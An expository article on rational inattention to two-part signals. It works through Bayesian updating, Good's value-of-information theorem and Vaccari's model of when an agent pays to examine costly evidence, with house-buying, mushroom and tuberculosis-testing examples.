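# Rational inattention to multi-part signals: paying to examine all of the evidence or acting on part of it

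## Beliefs, signals and what information is worth

Rational inattention is the study of how people choose what information to take in when doing so is costly. The economist Christopher Sims built its best-known theory, in which an agent chooses freely what to attend to and bears a cost that depends on how much she learns. A smaller family of models starts from evidence in two parts, one that everyone sees without trying and another that a person sees only by spending money, time or effort.

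A surveyor's report on a house is a multi-part signal. It opens with a half-page summary, followed by forty pages on roof timbers, drains and damp. A buyer can read the summary in a minute, but the rest would take her evening. Many buyers read only the summary before deciding whether to buy the house, so they act on part of the evidence even though they have all of it. To work out when this is sensible and how it affects people's beliefs, we need an account of how evidence should change a belief and what that change is worth to someone making a decision.

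### From prior to posterior

Suppose a house is either sound (state A) or has a serious defect (state B). The buyer's *prior*, p, is the probability she assigns to state A before she has seen any of the report. A *signal* is anything she can observe whose content is more likely in one state than in the other, and each part of the report is a signal that points to either A or B. The *accuracy* of a signal, θ, is the probability that it points to the true state. For simplicity, θ is usually assumed to be the same in both states, and it must be above one half, because a signal with an accuracy of one half would be no more informative than a coin toss. The buyer's *posterior* is the probability she assigns to A after seeing the signal.

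Bayes' rule leads from the prior to the posterior, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of A are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.7 is the same as odds of 7 to 3. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds of A = prior odds of A × likelihood ratio

A signal's likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that signal if A is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if B is true. The ratio is θ/(1 − θ) for a signal that points to A and (1 − θ)/θ for one that points to B.

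*Belief patterns with information processing* (Vaccari, 2024) opens with an example whose numbers can be used for the house. The prior probability of A is 0.7, and the first part of the signal, the summary, has an accuracy of 0.6. If the summary points to A, the buyer multiplies her prior odds of 7/3 by 3/2 and gets 7/2, a probability of about 0.78. If it points to B, she multiplies 7/3 by 2/3 and gets 14/9, or about 0.61. A more sceptical buyer with a prior of 0.3 moves to about 0.39 when the summary points to A. The two buyers still disagree, but both have multiplied their odds by 3/2 and moved towards A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains that people with different priors can agree on the likelihoods, in which case any dispute about what the evidence shows comes from their priors.

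The encyclopedia's worked example shows that strong evidence need not settle a question. About 0.9 per cent of the Americans alive on 1 January 2000 died during that year. Those who died were about ten times as likely to be 75 or older as those who lived. Learning that a randomly chosen American was 75 or older therefore multiplies the odds of death by about ten, but raises the probability to only 8.2 per cent.

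### Two parts of one signal

The body of the report is a second signal, to which Vaccari gives an accuracy of 0.8. Suppose the summary points to A and the body points to B. The body then has a likelihood ratio of 1/4, so reading it lowers the buyer's odds on A from 7/2 to 7/8, a probability of 0.47. She would have bought the house after reading only the summary, but she does not buy it after reading the whole report.

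Multiplying twice like this is legitimate only if the parts are *conditionally independent given the state*. For a house in a given state, that is, what the summary points to has no bearing on what the body points to. If σ1 and σ2 stand for what the two parts point to, and ω for the state, the condition is

P(σ1, σ2 | ω) = P(σ1 | ω) × P(σ2 | ω) for each state ω.

It fails if, for example, the surveyor copied the summary from a sentence in the body. A reader who multiplied by both likelihood ratios would then count the same observation twice.

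Vaccari calls the two parts "mutually independent" and leaves out the words about the state. Read literally, that cannot be what the model needs. Two signals that each tend to point to the truth also tend to agree with one another, so a buyer who is unsure about the house and sees the summary point to A has some reason to expect that the body will too. Given conditional independence, the probability that both parts point to A exceeds the product of their separate probabilities by

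p(1 − p)(2θ1 − 1)(2θ2 − 1),

where θ1 and θ2 are the accuracies of the first and second part. This is above zero for anyone unsure of the state, whenever both accuracies are above one half. With the numbers of the example the probability that both point to A is 0.36, against a product of about 0.335. One can contrive two informative signals that are independent outright for somebody with one particular prior, by building in an offsetting dependence within the states, but no such pair stays independent at every prior. The posteriors that Vaccari reports do come from the multiplication above, so the slip leaves them untouched. It does reach a later formula in the paper, for the probability of polarization, where two people given the same signal move in opposite directions and end further apart. That formula multiplies the separate probabilities of the two parts, as if they were independent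 outright. With a prior of 0.7 it puts the chance that the first part points to A and the second to B at about 0.21, whereas conditional independence gives 0.18.

### What a signal is worth

The *value of information* is the expected payoff of deciding after seeing the signal minus the expected payoff of deciding without it. The agent calculates both from her prior, before she sees the signal.

Suppose the buyer's payoff is 1 if she buys a sound house or refuses a defective one, and 0 otherwise. With a prior of 0.7 that the house is sound and no other information, she buys, and her expected payoff is 0.7. Suppose she then sees one signal with an accuracy of 0.8. With probability 0.62 it indicates that the house is sound, her posterior rises to 0.90, and she buys. With probability 0.38 it indicates that the house is defective, her posterior that it is sound falls to 0.37, and she refuses,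 which is right with probability 0.63. Her expected payoff is now 0.62 × 0.90 + 0.38 × 0.63, or 0.80, so the signal is worth 0.10 to her.

The same calculation for a signal with an accuracy of 0.6 gives her a posterior of either 0.78 or 0.61, and she buys in both cases. Her expected payoff is 0.54 × 0.78 + 0.46 × 0.61, which is 0.70, the same as without the signal. The signal is certain to move her belief, but it is worth nothing to her because no result would change what she does. Somebody with a prior of 0.55 would gain 0.05 from it. With these payoffs, the value of a signal is θ minus the larger of p and 1 − p when that difference is positive, and zero otherwise. An agent who is already 70 per cent sure therefore gains nothing from a single source that is right less than 70 per cent of the time.

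### Good's theorem

The signal did not make the buyer worse off in either calculation. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free evidence never lowers an agent's expected payoff. He was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts. Ayer considered a bet on a horse called Eclipse. The horse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact together with many more. If a probability is a relation between a hypothesis and some body of evidence, both figures are correct. Ayer asked why anyone should then prefer to bet on the figure based on more evidence. Good replied that doing so has an expected payoff at least as high.

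The proof is easiest to follow with V(b), the best expected payoff an agent can get when her probability for A is b. The expected payoff from any one action is a straight line in b, because it equals b times the payoff in state A plus (1 − b) times the payoff in state B. The agent takes the best action given her belief, so V is the upper edge of a set of straight lines. Such an edge is always convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on it never passes below it. For the house buyer, the two lines are b for buying and 1 − b for refusing, and their upper edge is shaped like the letter V, with its lowest point at b = 1/2.

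The other ingredient is that an agent's posteriors, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, average out to her prior. With the signal of accuracy 0.8, 0.62 × 0.90 + 0.38 × 0.37 comes back to 0.70. (Somebody who expected the evidence to make her more confident, on average, ought to be more confident already.) For a convex function the average of the values is at least as large as the value at the average, a fact that mathematicians call Jensen's inequality. Therefore

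expected V(posterior) ≥ V(prior).

The left side is the expected payoff of looking at a free signal and then acting, and the right side is the expected payoff of acting at once. The two are equal exactly when a single action is best whatever the signal turns out to be. This was the case with an accuracy of 0.6, where the posteriors of 0.61 and 0.78 both lay on the "buy" line. With an accuracy of 0.8, the posteriors fell on opposite sides of the kink, so the left side was larger.

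Good proved this without the convex picture. He compared choosing the best action for each result with choosing one action for all the results. The first can never do worse, because an agent who has seen the result can still do what she would have done without it. The convex picture is older than Good's note. In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms reports finding it in two unpublished pages by Frank Ramsey from the 1920s, and Torsell traces a closely related argument to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

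Skyrms points out that the theorem assumes looking does not disturb the thing that matters, as lighting a match to check that it is dry would. The agent must also be certain that she will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth drops the certainty about updating and finds that rationality can then require an agent to turn down free and relevant evidence. *Can free evidence be bad?* reaches a similar result for agents with imprecise beliefs, which no single probability can represent. Skyrms also describes an agent who follows Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which rates an act partly by what doing it would indicate about the world. This agent refuses a free look because it would lead to a choice that itself indicates something bad.

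Wheeler sets out the traditional Bayesian response that the supposed exceptions all involve a hidden cost of learning. That seems right for Costello's match, which the test used up. It fits Neth's agent less well, since she doubts her own future reasoning. Vaccari's decision-makers have no such doubts. They update by Bayes' rule and choose the best action, and reading does not alter the state, so when they leave evidence unread, the reason must be the cost of reading it.

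### When looking has a price

Let c be the *processing cost*, the cost to the agent of looking, in money, time or effort, measured in the same units as her payoff. The convexity step of the proof still holds, and so does the averaging of posteriors, but they no longer imply that she should look. If she looks, she now expects V(posterior) minus c, which is at least V(prior) only when c is no larger than the value of the information. Good's version relies on her being able to ignore the result without loss, but with a processing cost, an agent who looks and then does what she would have done anyway ends up worse off by c than if she had never looked.

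For the buyer with a prior of 0.7, a signal of accuracy 0.8 is worth 0.10. If looking costs her 0.05, she expects 0.75 from looking and 0.70 from deciding at once, so she should look. If it costs 0.15, she expects only 0.65 from looking, so she should decide at once. A signal of accuracy 0.6 is worth nothing to her, so she should not spend any time on it.

Already owning the report makes no difference. Vaccari compares it to an encyclopedia, which people can own without knowing its entries. Good had to address the same point, because his theorem concerns gathering more evidence and Ayer's puzzle concerned evidence already in hand. He answered that evidence in hand is a kind of record, and that consulting a record is itself an observation. The theorem therefore justifies consulting it "provided that the cost is negligible". That condition holds for a bettor with a few facts about a horse,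 but for someone with forty pages on drains, the effort of reading them may be the main consideration.

Ten years before Good's note, Anthony Downs pointed out in *Economic Theory of Political Action* that even free data take time to assimilate, and he applied the point to elections. A voter gains from picking the better party only if her vote decides the result, which is so unlikely that even a little effort spent becoming informed outweighs the expected gain. Economists call staying uninformed for this reason *rational ignorance*. Downs allowed that some people enjoy being well informed and that others need to be because they hope to sway votes or policy.

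His voter and the house buyer stop reading for different reasons. The voter may have no idea which party is better, and a little reading might easily change her mind, but changing her vote would achieve almost nothing. The buyer's choice determines whether she gets the house. She stops when the rest of the report is so unlikely to change that choice that reading it isn't worth an evening. The loyal party supporter in Vaccari's paper sees little point in studying the other side's platform for the same reason.

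## A signal with a free part and a costly part

The agent in Vaccari's model has the whole signal, as the buyer has the whole report, and must decide how much of it to examine before guessing which of two states, A or B, is true. Her payoff from a right guess is higher than from a wrong one by ΔU, which is the same in either state. For the house buyer, who gets 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one, ΔU is 1.

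The state and both parts of the signal are already fixed when the agent arrives. She knows how accurate each part is and what the second one costs to process, but not the state or what either part indicates. She sees the first part free and uses Bayes' rule to update her prior, p, to an *interim belief*, q, which is her probability for A after seeing that part. She then chooses whether to pay the processing cost, c, to see the second part too. From here on, *scrutiny* means paying to see both parts. Finally, she guesses the state and receives her payoff, less c if she paid.

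### The most she would pay

The agent's *willingness to pay* is the highest processing cost at which scrutiny is still worthwhile for her. If she stops after the first part, she guesses the state she thinks is more likely. Her *confidence* is the probability that this guess is right, which is the larger of q and 1 − q.

Suppose instead that she looks at the second part. If she would make the same guess whatever it pointed to, she has spent c for nothing. Otherwise she must guess A when it points to A and B when it points to B, because pointing to A raises her probability for A and pointing to B lowers it. Her guess is then right whenever the second part is, which happens with probability θ2.

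It may seem odd that q has disappeared from her chances. She hasn't forgotten her prior or the first part. They decide whether the second part is strong enough to overrule her, and once it is, the guess she ends up with is the one it points to, whether it overruled her or agreed with her. Scrutiny therefore lifts her chance of being right from her confidence to θ2, and

willingness to pay = ΔU × max{0, θ2 − max(q, 1 − q)}.

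The zero applies when the second part cannot change the agent's guess, which is exactly when her confidence is at least θ2. If she leans towards A, a second part pointing to B multiplies her odds on A, q/(1 − q), by (1 − θ2)/θ2, which brings them below even only when q is less than θ2. The same holds with the states swapped if she leans towards B.

The derivation requires the two parts to be independent given the state, so that the second part is still correct with probability θ2 after the agent has seen the first.

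Vaccari gets to the same place by a longer road, working from the prior instead of the interim belief. There are four ranges of the prior to consider when the first part points to A and another four when it points to B, which makes eight cases, each with its own expression for the willingness to pay. In case 2, where the first part points to A and the prior lies in a middling range, the expression is

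ΔU × [θ2(1 − p) − θ1p − θ1θ2(1 − 2p)] / [θ1p + (1 − θ1)(1 − p)].

The denominator is the probability that the first part points to A, and θ1p divided by it is q. So θ2 − q, written over the same denominator, has the numerator θ2[θ1p + (1 − θ1)(1 − p)] − θ1p, which expands to the one above. The other three nonzero expressions can be rewritten the same way. In terms of the interim belief there are only four cases, and each appears twice in the longer list, once for each possible result of the first part.

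| Interim belief q | Guess after the first part | What would change it | Willingness to pay | Case numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ2 or more | A | Nothing | 0 | 1 and 8 |
| From 1/2 to θ2 | A | A second part pointing to B | ΔU × (θ2 − q) | 2 and 7 |
| From 1 − θ2 to 1/2 | B | A second part pointing to A | ΔU × (θ2 − (1 − q)) | 3 and 6 |
| 1 − θ2 or less | B | Nothing | 0 | 4 and 5 |

### High and Low

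Vaccari's example has two agents, High and Low, with the same priors as the two house buyers, 0.7 and 0.3. The accuracies are again 0.6 and 0.8, ΔU is 1, and scrutiny costs 0.1. Each agent makes her own guess, and her payoff doesn't depend on what the other does.

Suppose the first part points to A. High's probability of A rises to 0.78 and Low's to 0.39. High would then pay at most 0.8 − 0.78, or about 0.02, for the second part. Low still thinks B is more likely, but with a confidence of only 0.61, so she would pay up to 0.19. If the second part costs 0.1, only Low examines it.

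The second part has a one-in-three chance of changing High's guess, but her figure is small because the change would hardly help her. If the second part pointed to B, her probability for A would fall to 0.47, and switching from A to B would raise her chance of being right from 0.47 to 0.53. A gain of about 0.07, one time in three, comes to 0.02. Low has a 0.43 chance of finding that the second part points to A. Her probability for A would then be 0.72, so switching to A would raise her chance of being right from 0.28 to 0.72. Multiplying that gain of 0.44 by the 0.43 chance gives 0.19.

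If the first part points to B, High's probability of A drops to 0.61, and High would pay up to 0.19 to read the second part. Low's drops to 0.22, which makes Low 78 per cent sure of B and willing to pay only 0.02, so only High reads on this time. In both cases, the first part contradicts the leaning of the person who reads on, which is how the same signal can later move their beliefs in opposite directions.

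Both of them benefit from seeing the first part before deciding whether to examine the second. If High had to decide beforehand, she would expect 0.8 minus the cost of 0.1, or 0.70, from examining the second part. She would also expect 0.70 from skipping it, because a first part with an accuracy of 0.6 can never change her guess by itself. When she can wait, she examines the second part only if the first points to B, which happens 46 per cent of the time, and she expects 0.74. The first part would be useless to her on its own, but it is worth 0.04 because it helps her decide when to examine the second.

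### What the simplifications do

Everyone in the model has the same payoffs and faces the same cost. Vaccari defends this assumption on the grounds that subjects in laboratory experiments usually share one payment scheme, and that it leaves prior beliefs as the only possible reason for two people to read different amounts. Different payoffs could also change how much people read. If High stood to gain 10 from a right guess instead of 1, her willingness to pay after a first part for A would be 0.22, and she would read on too.

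A right guess also pays the same whether the state is A or B. That suits a bet, but it is an awkward assumption for a house, since buying a bad one is usually worse than missing a good one. *Contrarian Incentives and Costly Social Learning* (2025), which concerns people who learn from one another's choices, has a formula that can deal with this. For an agent whose best choice flips at some cutoff belief t, and whose total stakes are the same as High's, the value of a signal is

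E|Q − t| − |q − t|,

where Q is her belief after seeing the signal and E stands for the expected value. When t is one half, this reduces to θ2 minus her confidence, or to zero if the signal cannot carry her across the cutoff. That is the formula for willingness to pay with ΔU equal to 1, so the two models agree where they overlap.

Now suppose that buying a defective house leaves the buyer 1.4 worse off than refusing it, and that refusing a sound one leaves her 0.6 worse off than buying it. She should buy only if she is at least 70 per cent sure that the house is sound. After a favourable summary she is 78 per cent sure, as High was, and would still buy. But the body of the report is now worth 0.16 to her instead of 0.02, because it might save her from buying a defective house, which is the worse mistake. At a cost of 0.1 she would read it. Whether a buyer reads on can therefore depend as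 much on her cutoff for buying as on her beliefs.

Symmetric accuracy is a different kind of simplification. It means that each part is as good at recognising state A as state B. Signals can also be lopsided. A nervous surveyor who flags every doubtful beam, for example, will seldom miss a defect but will often raise a false alarm. Vaccari concedes, citing a 1985 model by Calvert, that lopsided signals can be more useful to some decision-makers, but leaves them out because they would complicate the analysis for little benefit. If the second part were lopsided, an agent who followed it would be right with a probability that depended on which state she thought more likely, so q would stay in the formula.

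A signal needs at least two parts for an agent to see some of it and then decide whether to see more. If there were a third part, paying for the second would also buy the chance to go on to the third. *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025) reports an experiment in which people judge candidates and can buy signals about them at 5 cents each. Its benchmark for ideal behaviour counts the chance to buy more signals as part of what a signal is worth. With only one costly part, there is nothing further to buy, so the willingness to pay doesn't need a term for that chance.

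### What the processing cost stands for

The cost may be an expert's fee or the price of a database, but Vaccari also means it to cover time, the other things a person could have done with that time, and mental effort. The model combines all of these into one number and subtracts it from the payoff, as economists commonly do. In the general framework of *Modeling information acquisition* (2025), the agent may choose among all sorts of possible signals, each with a cost in the same units as her payoff, and a signal she cannot get has an infinite cost. Vaccari's agent has only two options once she has seen the first part: she can learn nothing more, at no cost, or see the second part for c. This cost is also the same whatever she believes, while the general framework lets the cost of a signal vary with the prior.

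A fixed price for a signal is a natural way to model ordinary choices. In *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update* (2025), for example, people can pay to learn about a vaccine. The model implies that they will pay to learn about one that isn't their first choice only if they think the news might be good enough to change their minds.

Fees and hours are easy to put in the same units as a payoff, but mental effort is not. To account for mental effort, Vaccari uses two theories from the psychology of persuasion. One is the Elaboration Likelihood Model, which Petty and Cacioppo (1986) set out in seven postulates in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*. They start from the idea that people want to hold correct opinions but vary in how much thinking they are willing or able to do to get them. One person who hears the Secretary of the Treasury propose a tax reform might go to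 the library, consult tax attorneys and rework her own taxes under the new rules, while another might simply trust the Secretary. Nobody has time to examine every message, so people have to choose which ones to examine, and Petty and Cacioppo assume that they make more effort when being right matters more to them. In the formula, ΔU represents how much being right matters.

The match with Petty and Cacioppo's account is inexact in two ways. In their account, thinking runs along a continuum, from ignoring the arguments to working through every one, whereas the agent in the model either sees the second part of the signal or doesn't. The easy cues that sway their less thoughtful listener, such as a speaker's attractiveness, may also have nothing to do with the truth, but the first part of the signal is always real evidence, and the agent gives it exactly the weight it deserves.

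The Heuristic-Systematic Model comes closer to the arithmetic. In its original form, Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, described a trade-off between the effort that a careful reading takes and the unreliability of simple rules such as trusting people one likes. A later account by Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, has people preferring the less effortful way of thinking but continuing until they are as confident as they want to be. They call this desired level of confidence the sufficiency threshold. Vaccari's agent has a threshold too, since by the formula above she reads on when

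max(q, 1 − q) < θ2 − c/ΔU.

In the example the right-hand side is 0.7. After a first part that favors A, High has confidence 0.78 and stops, while Low has confidence 0.61 and continues. Higher stakes raise the threshold and a higher cost lowers it, much as the psychologists would expect. But they treat the threshold as the confidence a person wants to reach, and the agent in the model has no such target. Her threshold also depends on how good the unread evidence is, so a reader who learns that the rest of a report is mostly padding should accept less confidence than before.

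Chaiken's first experiment varied the stakes. Students at the University of Massachusetts read an interview in which an administrator argued for less sleep or for a three-term year. Some expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, and the others expected to discuss a different one. The experimenter secretly timed their reading, and those who expected to discuss the same topic read for longer. They also changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, whereas the others responded more to whether the administrator was likable. The last contrast between the groups was statistically weak, but the difference in reading time was clear. Maheswaran and Chaiken later found that people with little at stake read carefully only when the message clashed with the easy cue. This is roughly what one would expect from a threshold, since a clash lowers a reader's confidence.

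*What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (Westbrook, Kester and Braver, 2013) put a price on mental effort using a memory task in which letters appear one at a time. In the easy version, participants said whether each letter matched the one before it, and in a hard version, whether it matched the letter four places back. After practising, they chose between $2.00 for repeating a hard version and a smaller sum for the easy one, which was adjusted after each choice until the two offers were about equally attractive. Younger adults valued the hard version at $2.00 the same as the easy one at $0.98, so the extra effort cost them $1.02. For older adults it cost $1.60. Pay depended on keeping up their effort, not on answering correctly, and harder versions lost more of their value even after the researchers allowed for poorer performance on them.

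A memory drill differs from a surveyor's report, and these participants had already felt how tiring each version was, whereas a reader deciding whether to start on forty pages has not. *Wagers for work*, which tries to separate the sources of such costs, also notes that some are external, such as the time a task takes, and others come from the mental operations it requires. Still, the measurements support the idea that people trade effort against money, so a model can reasonably include effort in the same sum as a payoff. The measurements fit less well with a cost that is the same for everyone, because some participants always took the easy task and others always took the hard one. Two buyers with the same prior and the same report might therefore read different amounts of it because one finds reading about drains more tiring.

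## How prior beliefs decide who pays

In Vaccari's example, the agent pays to read on when her confidence is below 0.7, that is, when her interim belief lies between 0.3 and 0.7. People with different priors reach different interim beliefs after reading the same first part, so to find out who pays, we have to work back to the priors.

A first part that points to A multiplies the odds on A by 3/2, so dividing the interim odds by 3/2 gives the prior odds. An interim belief of 0.3 has odds of 3/7, which come from prior odds of 2/7, or a probability of 0.22. An interim belief of 0.7 comes from a prior of 0.61. People with priors between 0.22 and 0.61 therefore pay after a first part that points to A. After a first part that points to B, the interim odds are multiplied by 3/2 instead, and the range is 0.39 to 0.78. The two ranges together divide people into five groups.

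| Prior for A | After a first part for A | After a first part for B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.22 | Stops | Stops |
| 0.22 to 0.39 | Reads on | Stops |
| 0.39 to 0.61 | Reads on | Reads on |
| 0.61 to 0.78 | Stops | Reads on |
| Above 0.78 | Stops | Stops |

For other numbers, let k = θ2 − c/ΔU, the confidence at which the agent stops. After a first part for A, she pays if her prior odds lie between

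(1 − k)/k × (1 − θ1)/θ1 and k/(1 − k) × (1 − θ1)/θ1,

and after a first part for B the last factor turns upside down. Vaccari gives the same limits as probabilities, in longer formulas.

### Extreme beliefs

As the cost falls towards zero, the ranges widen to 0.14–0.73 after a first part for A and 0.27–0.86 after one for B. Someone with a prior below 0.14 or above 0.86, which Vaccari calls extreme, would not pay anything for the second part.

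A buyer who is 90 per cent sure that the house is sound will buy it whatever the report contains. If both parts of the report point to a defect, her odds fall from 9 to 6 and then to 1.5, which still leaves her 60 per cent sure that it is sound. The limit of 0.86 corresponds to odds of 6 to 1, the product of the two parts' likelihood ratios, 3/2 and 4. A prior is extreme when it outweighs both parts of the signal together, so whether it is extreme depends on the evidence as well as on the person. If the body of the report had an accuracy of 0.95, the limit would rise to about 0.97, and the same buyer might well read it.

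De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, generalize this to any number of states and actions. They prove that information has value exactly when it has some chance of moving the agent to a belief at which her present choice is no longer best. Their insurance example shows how much the blank zones at either end depend on the choice being all-or-nothing. An owner chooses whether to insure something and for how much. With their figures, she buys no cover until she thinks the probability of a loss is about 0.334. Below that point, a small piece of news is worthless to her because she would still buy none. Above it, she adjusts her cover a little in response to any news, so even a small piece has some value, although halving the size of the news cuts its value to about a quarter. A house buyer who can haggle over the price is more like the insured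 owner than like Vaccari's agent, so forty pages on drains could be useful to her even if nothing in them would stop her from buying.

### Contrary news

Willingness to pay peaks at ΔU(θ2 − 1/2), or 0.3 in the example, when the first part cancels the agent's mild prior opinion and leaves her belief at exactly one half. This happens to an agent who started at 0.4 if the first part favours A, and to one who started at 0.6 if it favours B. An agent who started at one half would pay only 0.2, because the first part has already made her 60 per cent sure of A or B.

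High and Low each read on only after a first part that went against them, for a reason that doesn't depend on their particular numbers. Suppose an agent favours A with prior odds r > 1, and the first part has likelihood ratio L > 1. If the first part supports A, her odds on A rise to rL. If it goes against A, they fall to r/L, so her odds on whichever state she now thinks more likely are r/L or L/r, both smaller than rL. Contrary news therefore leaves her less confident than welcome news would, and a less confident agent will pay at least as much for the second part.

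Vaccari calls this a tendency for *disconfirmation* and finds it in everyone whose prior is neither extreme nor exactly one half. It affects what people do only when the cost falls between the two amounts they would pay. For High these amounts are 0.02 and 0.19, so she always reads on when the cost is below 0.02 and never does when it is above 0.19. At a cost of 0.1, people with priors of 0.22 to 0.39 or 0.61 to 0.78 treat the two kinds of news differently. People with more extreme priors ignore contrary news as well.

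After a first part that points to B, High has a 43 per cent chance of finding that the second part does too, and if it does, she will change her guess. Her extra scrutiny is therefore not a search for a reason to dismiss the first part, though an observer might mistake it for bias.

### When the summary is the better part

With Vaccari's numbers, the costly part is the more accurate one. Suppose instead that the surveyor writes a careful summary, with an accuracy of 0.8, and a padded body, with an accuracy of 0.6. A buyer whose prior is one half is 80 per cent sure after reading the summary. The body cannot change her mind, so she never reads it, even if reading it costs almost nothing.

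The people who might read on are now in two separate bands. At a cost close to zero, they are those with priors of 0.14 to 0.27 who see a summary for A and those with priors of 0.73 to 0.86 who see a summary for B. The outer limits are the same as before, since swapping the accuracies leaves the combined strength of the two parts unchanged. Everyone in between stops at the summary. Vaccari's definition classes these middle beliefs as extreme, even though they include those of people with no opinion. The people who read on held fairly strong beliefs that an accurate summary contradicted. Even they would pay at most 0.1, so the padded body has no readers at some costs at which many people would still have read the careful one.

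A gap can also open between the two ranges of priors when the second part is more accurate, if the cost c of reading it is high. The ranges meet only if c is at most ΔU(θ2 − θ1), which is 0.2 with the original accuracies. At a cost of 0.25, people with priors of 0.35 to 0.45 pay after a first part for A, and people with priors of 0.55 to 0.65 pay after one for B. Somebody with a prior of one half stops after the first part either way. The main text of Vaccari's paper gives θ2 ≥ θ1 as the whole condition for the ranges to meet, which is correct only when c is close to zero. The proof in the appendix gives the full condition.

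### Choosing before or after the first part

High can respond to contrary news only because she sees the first part before deciding whether to read the second. Being able to wait was worth 0.04 to her when reading the second part cost 0.1. At a cost of 0.12, it determines whether she ever reads that part. Reading the second part gains her 0.10 on average across what the first might point to, so she would not commit to reading it at the start. If she can wait, she reads it only after contrary news, when doing so is worth 0.19, and the plan is worth about 0.03 to her after costs.

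Waiting to see the first part before deciding whether to read the second never makes her worse off, but it can make her read more or less. At costs between 0.02 and 0.10, a High who must commit in advance always reads the second part, while one who can wait reads it less than half the time. At costs between 0.10 and 0.19, she never reads it if she must commit, but reads it 46 per cent of the time if she can wait. If people had to order the full report before seeing the summary, they would buy more when reports were cheap and none when reports were expensive.

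In *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of the timing of free draws on 156 students in Guatemala and California. Each student had to guess whether a jar was red or blue, which were equally likely. Sixty of the jar's 100 balls matched its colour. The students received four random draws free and could buy up to five more, at a price per draw set at random between 0 and 100 units of experimental money. A right guess paid 1,000 units and a wrong one 300. Some students saw all four free draws before deciding how many to buy, some saw two before and two after, and some saw none until they had decided.

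A student who believes with probability 9/13 (0.69) that the jar is red may have seen three red balls and one blue, with no free draws left. One or two more draws cannot change her guess, so she should buy either none or at least three. She may instead have seen two red balls, with two free draws left. Her belief is the same, but buying a single ball can now matter, because it breaks the tie if both free draws are blue.

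A student who cared only about her expected earnings would buy at prices below about 15 when free draws were still to come, and below about 6 when they were not. The students did buy more often when free draws were still to come, in 54 per cent of cases against 35 per cent. When the same students faced each arrangement in turn, the figures were 41 and 31 per cent. The theory predicts the reverse for a student whose evidence is tied, because any single draw can then settle her guess and free draws to come make buying less necessary. The students' choices fitted this prediction too. But prices were spread evenly from 0 to 100, so they should have bought in only about 15 and 6 per cent of cases, and they bought far more often. Their attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured separately, could not explain the difference. The extra purchases in the first comparison also did not lead to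 more right guesses, although the theory predicts that they would.

Waiting has the same advantage when the evidence comes in many small pieces. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) starts from a problem that Abraham Wald solved in the 1940s, in which a person can pay for one observation after another and stop at any time. If each observation is cheap enough, she keeps observing while her belief is in a middle range and acts as soon as it leaves that range. What she has already spent doesn't affect her decision, because her current belief reflects everything she has learned, so someone who has read thirty pages of the report should consider only what the last ten might change.

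### When one mistake is worse than the other

So far the middle of the range has been one half, because both mistakes have been equally bad. Now suppose someone has picked a mushroom that is edible in state A and would make her ill in state B. Eating a bad mushroom is a loss of 0.9 and throwing away a good one is a loss of 0.1, so she should eat it only if she is at least 90 per cent sure that it is edible. She has already looked at it, which is the free first part of the signal. A more careful test, with an accuracy of 0.8, would take up her evening.

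If looking has left her at one half, she should skip the test. The best result would take her only to 0.8, and she would still throw the mushroom away. If looking has left her at 0.85, the test is worth about 0.04, because a good result would take her to 0.96 and she could eat it. For an agent with a threshold t, whose wrong choice of A costs t and whose wrong choice of B costs 1 − t, the value of the second part when her interim belief q is below t is

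(1 − t) × q × θ2 − t × (1 − q) × (1 − θ2),

or zero if that is negative. The positive term is what she saves when the test rightly moves her to A, and the negative term is what she loses when it wrongly does. The value rises with q until q reaches t and then falls. For the mushroom picker it peaks at 0.054, when she is exactly 90 per cent sure.

People would pay something for the test if their prior is between 0.60 and 0.96 when the mushroom looked edible, or between 0.77 and 0.98 when it did not. Somebody who started at 0.5 never takes the test, while somebody who started at 0.9, an extreme prior when both mistakes are equally bad, is among the keenest to take it. The claim that moderates read most is therefore a claim about people near their own threshold. *Contrarian Incentives and Costly Social Learning* proves a matching result for every kind of signal. Its lemma shows that, for a fixed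 belief, a signal is most valuable when the threshold equals that belief.

The tendency to examine contrary evidence more closely can also reverse. Suppose the picker starts out 80 per cent sure that the mushroom is edible. If it looks edible, her belief rises to 0.86 and she would pay up to 0.043 for the test. If it looks bad, her belief falls to 0.73 and she would pay at most 0.009. If the test costs 0.02, she tests the mushroom that seems to confirm her opinion and throws the other away. Vaccari treats the extra scrutiny of contrary evidence as following directly from Bayesian updating and rational choice, but it also requires the two mistakes to be about equally bad.

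Doctors have used this reasoning since Pauker and Kassirer set it out in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor estimates the probability of disease from symptoms and history. If it is low enough she neither tests nor treats, if it is high enough she treats without testing, and in between she orders the test and follows its result. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews how this works for tuberculosis in patients with HIV. It uses thresholds from an earlier study, led by co-author Tom Boyles, that inferred them from doctors' choices in imaginary cases. For a stable hospital patient, the doctors would treat once the probability reached 79.6 per cent, so a rapid molecular test called Xpert is useful between 8.2 and 97 per cent. For an unstable patient, who might die without treatment, they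 would treat at 3.4 per cent, and the test is useful between 0.08 and 23 per cent.

Because the test is the same in both cases, it is worth doing over the same range relative to the treatment threshold: when the prior odds of tuberculosis are between about a forty-fourth of the threshold odds and a little over eight times them. The width of this range depends on the quality of the test, and its position depends on the stakes. A doctor who thinks there is an even chance of tuberculosis should order the test for the stable patient and treat the unstable one at once. These ranges leave out the cost of the test, as Vaccari's widest ranges do. De Rooij and colleagues note that a costly or harmful test may not be worth doing near the edges.

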